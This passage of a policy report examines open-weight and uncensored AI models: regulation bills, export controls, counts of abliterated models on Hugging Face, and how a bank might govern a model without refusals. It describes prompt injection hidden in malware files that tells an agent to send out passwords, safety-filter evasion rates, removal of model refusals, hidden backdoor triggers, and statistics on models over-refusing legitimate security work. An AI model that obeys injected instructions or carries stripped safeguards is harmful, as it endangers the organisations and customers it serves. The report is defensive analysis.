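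The signatories argue that open weights let a startup or university build on an advanced model without training one, and let customers control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that open models improve security, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability, and because outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

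They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their comparison with open-source software fails on this point. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, its maintainers fix it and most users install the fix, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals won't install a version that restores them.

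The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a product that a company can withdraw, but thousands of people may already have an open-weight model by the time anyone demonstrates the harm it caused.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign the letter. Three days after it appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the likely misusers are not legitimate American businesses.

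Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. For that danger, it doesn't matter whether anyone publishes the weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and here he thinks open weights may be riskier, because nobody can easily monitor their use or withdraw them. He proposes three measures:

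- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of answers from someone else's.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

He did not say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests, so *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the statement ambiguous. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so supporting only harmless open models may soon mean opposing the best ones.

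Much would depend on how the testers treat modification. If they test the model as released, its developer can pass by training it to refuse. If they first remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a capable enough model may fail unless filtering or a newer method has kept the dangerous ability out of the weights. A closed model with the same ability could pass because its developer keeps control of the safeguards. A strict test would therefore mostly affect open releases, even though the rule applied to open and closed models alike.

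### Defenders, attackers and the risk a release adds

Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the field. In computer security, a defender with a good model can find a flaw and distribute a fix within days. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows that open weights can help in an emergency. In biology, by contrast, Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. If he is right, a single rule for dangerous abilities would be too lax for biology or too strict for security work.

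The law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities removes nearly every technical control, but argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face counts against restricting defenders. The attacking agent belonged to a closed laboratory, which had deliberately reduced the agent's refusals for a test. The commercial models that Hugging Face's staff were using blocked their work.

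The firm also expects restrictions to stop only weaker attackers, since a government can train its own model or steal one. Restrictions would still have some value, because weak attackers far outnumber strong ones and have the most to gain from a model's help.

A release adds danger only if it lets people do harm they couldn't already do. Mishcon de Reya cites work by the UK AI Security Institute to argue for considering how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier, as well as whether its weights are open. By this standard, an open model that trails several others adds little danger, while the first with a new dangerous ability could add a great deal. Regulators would therefore need to focus on the leading open model, which may well come from China.

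Astral Codex Ten is neutral about open weights and doubts that banning them in advance is worth the political effort. It expects AI to make attacks somewhat worse before it makes them catastrophic, and governments to ban open models after the first serious incident. But it acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

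A ban imposed only after an attack would stop the next release, but it wouldn't withdraw the model used or any altered copies of it. How much that matters depends on how dangerous that model already is.

### Competition and commercial interests

Critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its closed models from cheaper competitors. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that who had not signed the letter was more interesting than who had, according to The Next Web. Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are sincere but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper models.

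The letter's signatories have money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and Venice and Featherless sell access to the altered models. These interests help explain who signed, but they don't show whose argument is right.

Mishcon de Reya objects that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team can. Amodei's answer is to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The firm thinks this is the right structure but doesn't want AI laboratories alone to set the threshold.

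### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are six months behind closed ones, the best open model today is about as good as the best closed model was six months ago. Recent estimates of the gap are fairly close together. Mozilla estimated it at just over four months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Astral Codex Ten puts it at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

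Mozilla promotes open source software and might be expected to favour a small number, but the gap is short even by the larger estimate. The gap also varies by task. In the British and American institutes' simulated network attack, for example, Kimi K3 was further behind the best American models than "four months" might suggest. All these estimates compare only models that outsiders can test, and laboratories may have better ones they haven't released.

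Governments can treat the lag between closed and open models as a warning period. If testers find in January that a closed model can break into hospital networks, an open model may be able to do it by summer. That gives hospitals time to fix some of their weaknesses, but Congress rarely passes a law that quickly.

The short gap also limits what the United States could achieve by restricting only American open models, because customers and criminals would switch to Chinese models of similar quality. Security researchers would also lose access to the American models.

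### Bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three bills in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI.

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
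- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and rely on independent organisations for the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill they hadn't passed by then. Democrats will control both houses from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

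Other drafts would give the government less power or protect companies from state laws. A Senate draft from September combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would let the government stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On 30 November Amodei published another outline that included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

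A power to block release suits open weights in one respect, because it applies while the developer still has the only copy. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, fits closed services better. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, but an open-weight developer could shut down its own website and not the copies on other people's computers.

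Many open releases might escape that bill anyway. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, where an operator offers the system to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away could easily fall below the revenue threshold, even if the model was dangerous.

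People who only remove refusals would mostly fall outside these bills too. The original FRONTIER Act would give the regulator 180 days to define a "substantial" modification, according to its official summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). That definition might cover abliteration, but the bill's main duties fall on large frontier developers, and the startup that fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model would be far too small to count as one.

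American law is also harder to enforce against a Chinese developer. A regulator could order Hugging Face to take down Moonshot's next model, but people could still download it from a Chinese site. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

In early August, the Trump administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models but kept the text private. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. If so, a company planning an open release faces an approval process whose rules it may not be able to read.

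Some proposals would encourage American open models as alternatives to Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in September would promote adoption of the American models and publicise the risks of the Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Laboratories also want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that any laboratory using the exemption should have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This might reduce dependence on China, but people could remove the refusals from those models as easily as from Qwen.

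The House report on Chinese models recommends restricting their use. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House report's sponsors want to keep the models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. These measures could protect an agency from hidden faults in a model, but would not affect a criminal who runs the same model at home.

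### What export controls can reach

Export controls restrict what people may send to other countries or give to foreign nationals. The government can apply them to a closed model because its developer still decides who gets access, but the result can be clumsy. A June 2026 order required a licence for any foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). More than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the administration to lift the restrictions (Reuters, *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models*, 2026), which suggests that defenders want access to the best closed models as well as to open ones.

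China's draft controls take the opposite approach and would restrict the transfer of weights, not online access.

American export rules generally don't cover technology already published without restrictions. The Biden administration followed this principle in a January 2025 rule that required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

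A government could act earlier by requiring a licence before a developer publishes weights where foreigners can download them. In the United States, this might conflict with free speech protections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas. It is less clear whether this reasoning covers model weights, which are billions of numbers that no one wrote or can read.

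Even a valid US export licensing rule would do little about altered models. A hobbyist in Europe can download Qwen from a Chinese company and remove its refusals without any American exporting anything.

Chips are easier to control than models because they are scarce physical objects that investigators can trace. Mishcon de Reya considers computing power the only thing that export controls can realistically restrict. Chip controls affect future models, not those already on Hugging Face. Developers can also get round the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting chips abroad in this way. Lawmakers also want to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

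If these controls work, they will delay closed Chinese models, such as a secret military one, as well as open models such as the next Qwen. Amodei favours them for this reason. For a company that relies on free Chinese models, they could mean slower improvements.

### Who makes and copies altered models

Many small producers make most of the altered models, but a few accounts make most of the copies that people can easily run. 10a Labs (2026) found this in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by searching Hugging Face with 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewing everything that 15 prolific producers had published. The study covered repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026.

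The search found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 classified them and rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant, which left 12,360:

- 3,471 original altered models, whose makers had intentionally removed or weakened the safeguards;
- 8,164 compressed copies, which redistributors had repackaged for home computers and similar hardware;
- 547 merges;
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61 percent of them made only one. Redistributors repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, but the number varied widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each.

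Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. The largest, with 2,905 copies, takes requests from users and has partly automated the work. Another belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, mostly ordinary ones.

Automation has increased the supply of originals. Producers released about 89 a month before Heretic appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months. Heretic accounted for just over half of the new originals in early 2026.

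Models of Chinese origin account for 38 percent of the altered-model repositories and Western ones for 57 percent. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the popularity of Qwen, not to a preference for Chinese models. Restricting only Chinese models would therefore leave many Llama, Gemma and Mistral models available to alter.

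10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. About 16 percent of the applications process documents, and some of those are presumably harmless.

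No person checked a sample of these classifications, and 10a Labs did not measure the classifier's error rate. GPT-5 had agreed closely with Sokhansanj about whether models complied with requests, but judging what a piece of software is for is a different task. The 25 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate, and it counts projects, not users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) between them, an average of seven each, which suggests that most attracted little interest.

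### Why the counts differ

Published counts of altered models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mainly because researchers count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories found in 2025 by words such as "uncensored" | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Uncensored models, including some that never had safeguards | 11,598 |
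| 10a Labs | Originals only, to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |

NPR's figure covers only one method of removing refusals, so it should be lower than a count of every method.

Heretic's creator claims that people have made over 3,500 models with the tool. That is harder to reconcile with 10a Labs' figures, which put the number of originals made by Heretic users at roughly 800 by early March. The creator may be including repackaged copies or models made later.

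10a Labs' count of 3,471 repositories is the best starting point for estimating how many models people have altered, though some may hold the same weights. An estimate of how many files a website would have to delete should also include copies. All these numbers leave out private files, and 10a Labs did not search ModelScope, a large Chinese site for sharing models.

### What deleting them would achieve

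Suppose Hugging Face deleted all the originals that 10a Labs found, leaving aside merges and datasets. The originals and compressed copies together fill 11,635 repositories, so the effect would be:

$$\frac{3{,}471}{3{,}471 + 8{,}164} = \frac{3{,}471}{11{,}635} \approx 30\%$$

Deleting the work of more than a thousand producers would remove 30 percent of the repositories. The other 70 percent would still work, because a compressed copy doesn't need the original to run. Deleting the copies made by the three largest redistributors would remove 4,205 repositories, or 36 percent of the total. Doing both would remove about two-thirds.

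Neither step would remove copies that people had already downloaded. They could upload the file again under a name that didn't mention "uncensored", or share it on another site. As long as the original Qwen or Llama remained available, anyone could also use Heretic to make a new uncensored version. One of the three largest redistributors has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of that redistributor's 936 compressed models remain available elsewhere. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account or why.

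Deletion could still reduce casual use. The number of new applications on GitHub began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before Heretic increased the supply of altered models. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program and model library that lets people install a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43 percent of the applications, compared with 14 percent for direct downloads from Hugging Face. If Ollama removed its uncensored models, beginners would have to find and set up the files themselves. That might deter someone acting on impulse, but not a criminal who sells hacking tools.

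A platform that deleted whole accounts would also remove legitimate work. The student in Cyprus mostly converts ordinary models, and some people who use altered ones are authorised security testers. A narrower rule could target models that their makers advertise for crime, or require redistributors to name the original model and state that its refusals had been removed. Labelling would help honest buyers and leave the models available to them, but dishonest uploaders would ignore the requirement.

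Hugging Face hosts thousands of repositories whose names show that their makers have removed refusals, so it evidently doesn't treat this as sufficient reason to delete a model. Its public reply to critics, which Yacine Jernite gave to CBS News, is that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". That is a fair objection to deleting all such models, but it doesn't explain how the company decides which ones are harmful enough to remove.

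### What inference providers could check

Some companies run altered models for their customers and advertise that they do. Featherless listed 781 uncensored models in 2026. Venice offers an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens, as well as a version of a Chinese GLM model altered with Heretic, according to 10a Labs. Unlike a website that only distributes files, these companies handle every request, so they can identify customers, look for misuse and close accounts.

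Providers matter most for very large models. Producers mostly alter small models that run on home computers, and 41 percent of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion, and using an altered version of a model that size will usually require a provider or expensive rented servers. Rules for providers would therefore apply to many of the models that worry experts most, at least until smaller models can do the same things.

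Identity checks would help investigators but deter some legitimate users, such as a journalist investigating an extremist group or a victim of abuse who wants to discuss it privately. Thieves may also steal the passport copies that providers store. Criminals can use stolen identities or choose a provider in another country, so Abliteration is right that the checks are imperfect. A reasonable compromise might be to let anonymous customers use ordinary chat but require identification for automated hacking tools and high-volume access.

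A misuse classifier is software that reads requests or answers and flags those that look dangerous. How often its flags are correct depends heavily on how common misuse is. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones. If 100 out of a million requests are malicious, it will flag 95 of those and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. If 50,000 are malicious, it will catch 47,500 and wrongly flag 9,500, so more than four flags in five will be correct.

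Judging by these invented numbers, monitoring makes more sense at a service that attracts many criminals than at a general office chatbot. But the legitimate customers of an uncensored service are unusually hard for software to recognise. If the classifier blocks a malware analyst's requests, the analyst has no reason to use the service. The service would do better to flag suspicious patterns for human review, such as a customer sending attack code aimed at several unrelated companies. However, a person would then have to read some customers' prompts, which the law firm with the bribery memo wanted to avoid.

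A law could set minimum duties for all providers, such as investigating credible complaints, closing accounts used for serious crime and keeping limited records for a fixed time. This would be less intrusive than screening every prompt and would give courts a clearer standard than general negligence law does. The main federal bills focus on developers, and the Kill Switch Act's revenue test would exclude most small hosts.

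Legitimate researchers would need a way to keep working. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models so they can find and fix flaws, The Next Web reports. Mishcon de Reya also favours different levels of access with real accountability. An inference provider could similarly vet a security firm once and then let it work without constant blocks. Independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them would find it harder to qualify.

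### Comparing the proposals

The measures below affect different people, and each has an obvious way round it.

| Measure | What it could stop | Who would bear the cost | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, with a power to block | New models with dangerous abilities | Developers, and everyone who wanted a blocked model | Publish from a country without the rule |
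| Keeping Chinese models out of government systems | Hidden faults in official work | Agencies and contractors | Use a renamed or re-trained Chinese model |
| Chip export controls | Some future Chinese models, open or closed | Chipmakers and foreign customers | Smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| Deleting altered models | Casual downloads | Hobbyists, testers and users of the same accounts' ordinary models | Upload again, use another site or repeat the alteration |
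| Duties on inference providers | Misuse of models too large to run at home | Providers, and customers who need privacy | Use a foreign provider, a false identity or rented servers |

The best choice depends on which harm a government most wants to prevent. If a model could help a novice cause a pandemic, that would justify testing it strictly with its refusals removed, because one successful attack could kill millions of people and nobody could recall the weights. Testers would need access to every leading open model, including Chinese ones, and the government would have to accept that it could delay some foreign releases but not prevent them.

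Testing before release would do much less to reduce fraud. Small models that people downloaded years ago can already write convincing scam messages, so blocking next year's best model would deprive companies of a useful tool and leave most scammers unaffected. Banks and the police would probably achieve more by targeting the payments and accounts that scammers use, whichever model wrote the messages.

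Cyberattacks are an intermediate case. Better models seem to make attackers more capable, but defenders need the same models, and most software flaws can be fixed. Governments therefore have a stronger case for imposing duties on companies that host the largest altered models, while giving verified defenders quick access, than for a general ban on open weights.

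## How can an organisation govern a model that no longer refuses?

Whatever lawmakers decide, an organisation that runs a model without refusals has to set its own limits on what people do with it. It can use a policy layer of filters, permissions and logs, but how many refusals it removes and which systems and data the model can reach matter more. Filters catch most obvious misuse, but they raise many false alarms, especially for the security staff who are most likely to need such a model.

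Suppose a bank's security team wants a model to help analyse malicious email attachments, and the closed model it normally uses often refuses.

### Defining the refused task

"Malware analysis" is too broad a reason to alter a model. A security team may want an explanation of what a malicious file does, a rule for detecting similar files, or a new variant of the malware to test the rule. An attacker could use the variant directly but would gain much less from the explanation or the rule.

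*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging such requests by five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous the attack would be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users make the request, and how technically complex it is. By these standards, the bank has a strong case for asking the model to explain files, but a weaker one for asking it to write variants.

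The team should then save about 100 real requests that its model refused or answered evasively. An overall refusal rate could hide high rates on particular tasks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, but 34.3 percent of those about malware analysis and none about log analysis. These figures include vague answers, so outright refusals were probably rarer.

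### Trying an unmodified model first

The team should try its saved requests on an unmodified open-weight model, and on a vetted-access service if the bank qualifies for one. In the competition data, Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6 percent of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5 percent, so changing models may solve much of the problem.

The models also refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. When Campbell and colleagues removed such statements from a set of requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. A bank whose software says this in every request may be causing some of its refusals.

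Analysts also need to check that the answers are right, using malware they already understand. If an unmodified model handles 95 of the 100 requests well, the analysts can probably do the other five by hand, and the bank doesn't need to alter the model.

### Choosing the narrowest change

If the unmodified model still refuses too much, the bank can change its instructions, adjust its internal activity as it runs, fine-tune it on malware analysis, or abliterate it. Abliteration is usually the broadest of these changes, so the bank should try it last.

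To compare the results, the team also needs test requests that the model should still refuse, such as requests for help with fraud. In an invented example, the fine-tuned model answers 96 of the 100 malware requests and still refuses 90 of 100 fraud requests. The abliterated model answers 99 malware requests but refuses only five fraud requests. The bank should choose the fine-tuned model, because three more malware answers aren't worth using a model that would help an employee defraud customers.

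Removing only some refusals may not always work. García-Ferrero and colleagues removed refusals on political subjects while keeping those on harmful ones, but political questions are fairly easy to tell apart from requests for help with crime. Requests to explain malware and requests to write it are much more alike, so it may be harder to change the model's response to only one of them.

The bank can also keep its ordinary model for most work and send the altered model only the requests that the ordinary one refuses. Most employees then never need access to the altered model, whichever method the bank used to make it.

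### Harmful answers and harmful actions

A model that can only write text does no damage outside the conversation unless someone acts on its answer. If an analyst asks for a malware variant, such a model only returns the code, whereas an agent with command-line access could also run it before anyone had read it.

Malware analysis is a risky job for an agent because attackers write the material it reads. An attacker who expects the bank to use AI can hide instructions in a malicious file, perhaps telling the agent to send the bank's passwords to an outside address. Specialised filters can detect many such instructions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compared 33 filters and general-purpose models used as filters. One detector, PIGuard, caught 92.1 percent of hidden or overriding instructions and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of harmless inputs. It still missed about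 eight attacks in 100, and *BELLS-O* didn't test agents.

The bank should therefore assume that attackers will sometimes hijack the agent, and limit the damage it can do. It could let the agent open files in an isolated laboratory and write a report, but give it no internet access, no connection to the bank's other systems and no real passwords. Keeping passwords out matters even if the isolation looks secure. According to OpenAI, a model in the July attack on Hugging Face combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers.

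### What each control can and cannot do

The bank's policy layer would combine several controls, since each misses some kinds of failure.

| Control | What it can prevent or reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests | Plainly prohibited requests | Disguised requests, and harmless-looking steps in a harmful plan |
| Filter on answers | Harmful answers to innocent-looking requests | Wrong analysis, and actions an agent has already taken |
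| User permissions | Use by staff who don't need the model | Misuse by an authorised analyst or with a stolen account |
| Isolated network | Malware or an agent reaching other systems | Flaws in the isolation, and information that people carry out |
| Limits on tools | Actions outside the agent's task | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Logs | Who asked for what, and what the agent did | Harm that happens before anyone reads them |
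| Human approval | Unusual or irreversible actions | Dangers the approver doesn't understand, or approves out of habit |

Some vendors sell these controls together with an altered model. The policy layer described in Abliteration's *The unrestricted LLM platform for high-risk industries* can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, and records a reason. A sample policy in the company's *LLMs for Security Teams* allows exploit writing, escalates requests for social-engineering templates, and limits how much each user can send. It also has a list of approved phrases, including "penetration testing". If the software treats requests as legitimate because they contain such a phrase, a dishonest employee can add one to a harmful request.

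The bank should check what the logs contain. An investigator learns much less from a record that the policy layer allowed a request at 14:32 than from the text of the request and the answer. But full logs would contain working malware and perhaps customers' data, so the bank has to protect them and limit who can read them.

### How well filters work

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends specifying whether a filter checks requests, answers or both, which subjects it covers, the confidence threshold for blocking, and what happens after a block. The bank might turn off the filter's cybersecurity category for the malware team, since nearly all the team's work would trigger it, and keep the fraud and weapons categories.

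Unfortunately for the bank, fraud is one of the subjects on which filters differ most. Waibl and colleagues grouped scams, fraud and phishing with other kinds of manipulation, and the systems they tested caught on average 74 percent of harmful requests in that category. The best specialised filter overall, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, caught 93 percent, while OpenAI's free moderation service caught 38 percent.

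Qwen3Guard caught 94.9 percent of harmful requests across all categories and wrongly flagged none of 300 harmless ones. A bank can't expect the same result for its malware team, because the test excluded borderline requests, which make up most of what malware analysts write. Security-related words can trigger false flags. In *SkillGate* (2026), a study of scanners that check files for coding agents, scanners that matched such words flagged far more legitimate files than a tool that used a model to judge the context.

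Test results can also differ greatly for filters in the same family. Waibl and colleagues found that the small filter ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged no harmless ones. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 filters on different material, found that the ShieldGemma filters were much more likely to flag safe content than to miss unsafe content. The bank therefore needs to test a filter on its own staff's requests.

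A filter may also contribute less to safety than its test results suggest. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models protected by a filter on disguised harmful requests. The filter accounted for only 41 to 45 percent of the refusals, and the models' own training accounted for the rest. If the bank removes that training, it could lose more than half of the refusals it expected. If analysts will give the model screenshots, the bank also needs a filter that reads images, because a text filter can't check them.

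### How many alarms would be correct?

Suppose the bank's staff send the model 10,000 requests, of which 20 are prohibited. A filter catches 95 percent of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. It stops 19 prohibited requests, misses one, and blocks about 100 of the 9,980 legitimate ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

$$\frac{19}{19 + (0.01 \times 9{,}980)} = \frac{19}{118.8} \approx 16\%$$

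The filter makes the right decision on 99 percent of all requests, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right on 99.8 percent, because only 0.2 percent of requests are prohibited. For this reason, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against judging such systems by accuracy alone. The bank should check what share of alarms are correct and what share of prohibited requests the filter catches.

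The 1 percent figure is realistic for some filters but too low for others. Four filters in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 2.2 percent of harmless requests. *PGuard* (2026) found that versions of its own filter wrongly blocked about 4 to 5 percent of requests in ordinary text traffic. The rate could be much higher for a malware team, given that the models in the student competition refused about a third of malware-analysis requests. The table shows how the workload would change with the false-alarm rate if the filter still caught 19 of the 20 prohibited requests and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alarm.

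| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 66% | 5 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 16% | 20 hours |
| 5% | 499 | 4% | 86 hours |
| 30% | 2,994 | 0.6% | 502 hours |

If the bank receives 10,000 requests a month and 1 percent raise alarms, one person could review those alarms in about half a week. If it receives that many requests a day, it would need two or three full-time reviewers. They would have to know enough about malware to tell analysis from misuse and ideally wouldn't belong to the team they were checking, and few banks have many such people to spare.

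Reviewers who see five false alarms for every real one may start approving requests without reading them properly. They may also set the filter to ignore whatever keeps causing alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes this problem in security teams' detection rules, where exceptions made to silence false alarms build up and stay in place. The bank should give each exception an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

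Reviewing alarms cannot find the one prohibited request that the filter missed. If the bank also checked a random 100 of the 9,881 requests that raised no alarm, it would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If one employee made all 20 prohibited requests, the 19 alarms should be enough to identify him, but if 20 employees made one each, one of them would escape notice. For requests that could do serious damage, the bank has to rely on isolating the model and limiting its tools.

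### Checking weights that someone else has altered

A bank that lacks the skill to modify a model may download one that someone else has modified. Casper and colleagues point out that many parties often modify the same open-weight model, and any of them could add harmful behaviour.

The bank should first ask for a record of which models this one was derived from, and check what it can by comparing the weights with the developer's original. Large differences would be suspicious if the maker claims only to have suppressed refusals, but small ones offer little reassurance, because a minor change could still add a hidden behaviour.

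The bank also needs to check that it has the right file. A publisher can provide a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the bank calculates the same hash from its copy, and got the publisher's hash from a trustworthy source, nobody has changed the file since the publisher calculated the hash. But a dishonest modifier can publish a correct hash for a harmful model.

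Some older model file formats can run code on the bank's computer when someone loads the model. The safetensors format avoids this by storing the weights as plain data. A repository may still include separate programs that the model needs in order to run, so the security team should read these programs and first load the model on an isolated machine.

None of these checks can rule out a hidden behaviour, and testing may not reveal one. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a model can behave well until a particular trigger appears. If the bank has the skill, it would be safer for it to start with the developer's original model and make the change itself. The bank would then not have to trust an anonymous modifier, though it would still have to trust the developer.

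Official guidance covers some of these checks but is still incomplete. The slides for *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) list data provenance, secure updates and monitoring after deployment among the topics AI security guidance should cover. NIST says its earlier publication, SP 800-218A, identifies the security-critical parts of a model and recommends ways to protect them.

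NIST plans separate guidance for organisations that adapt language models and for those that use agents, as part of a project currently called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST (2026) published a draft outline for predictive AI in January, but by 20 October it had not listed a finished version for language models. The project is mainly about protecting information and systems, so the bank would still have to decide which requests to prohibit.

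### Testing again after each change

The bank should repeat its tests whenever it alters or compresses the model, changes its instructions, updates a filter or gives an agent a new tool. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the refusals that the bank meant to keep. A new tool can turn a bad answer into a harmful action, even though it doesn't change the model's answers.

The bank should test both the original and the altered model on the malware requests, prohibited requests on other subjects, and ordinary security work. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 collections of requests for malicious code. On one collection from 2024, 11 models refused an average of only 29 percent of the requests. They refused 40 percent of text-only requests but 12 percent of those that included existing code. Malware analysts usually supply code, so the bank should separately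 test requests that include it.

The bank needs to test what an agent does as well as what it writes. The review describes RedCode, a test collection that runs agents in an isolated environment and checks the results, so testers can tell a refusal from a failed attempt. The bank could test the same way whether instructions hidden in a malicious file make its agent try to leave the laboratory. It should also test routine choices, such as which of several alerts to investigate first, because Fafuła found that abliteration can change a model's unrelated decisions.

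Ordinary models may refuse to write the prohibited requests needed for these tests. Waibl and colleagues used uncensored models, including Dolphin's version made with Venice, to write many of their examples. At first, a filter based on a Mistral model scored suspiciously high, at about 97 percent. Dolphin's model also came from Mistral, and the researchers suspected that the filter was recognising the writing style. After they paraphrased the examples, its score fell to 94 percent. A bank that uses a model to write its tests should choose one from a different family than the filter being tested.

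### Can't the bank just switch the controls off?

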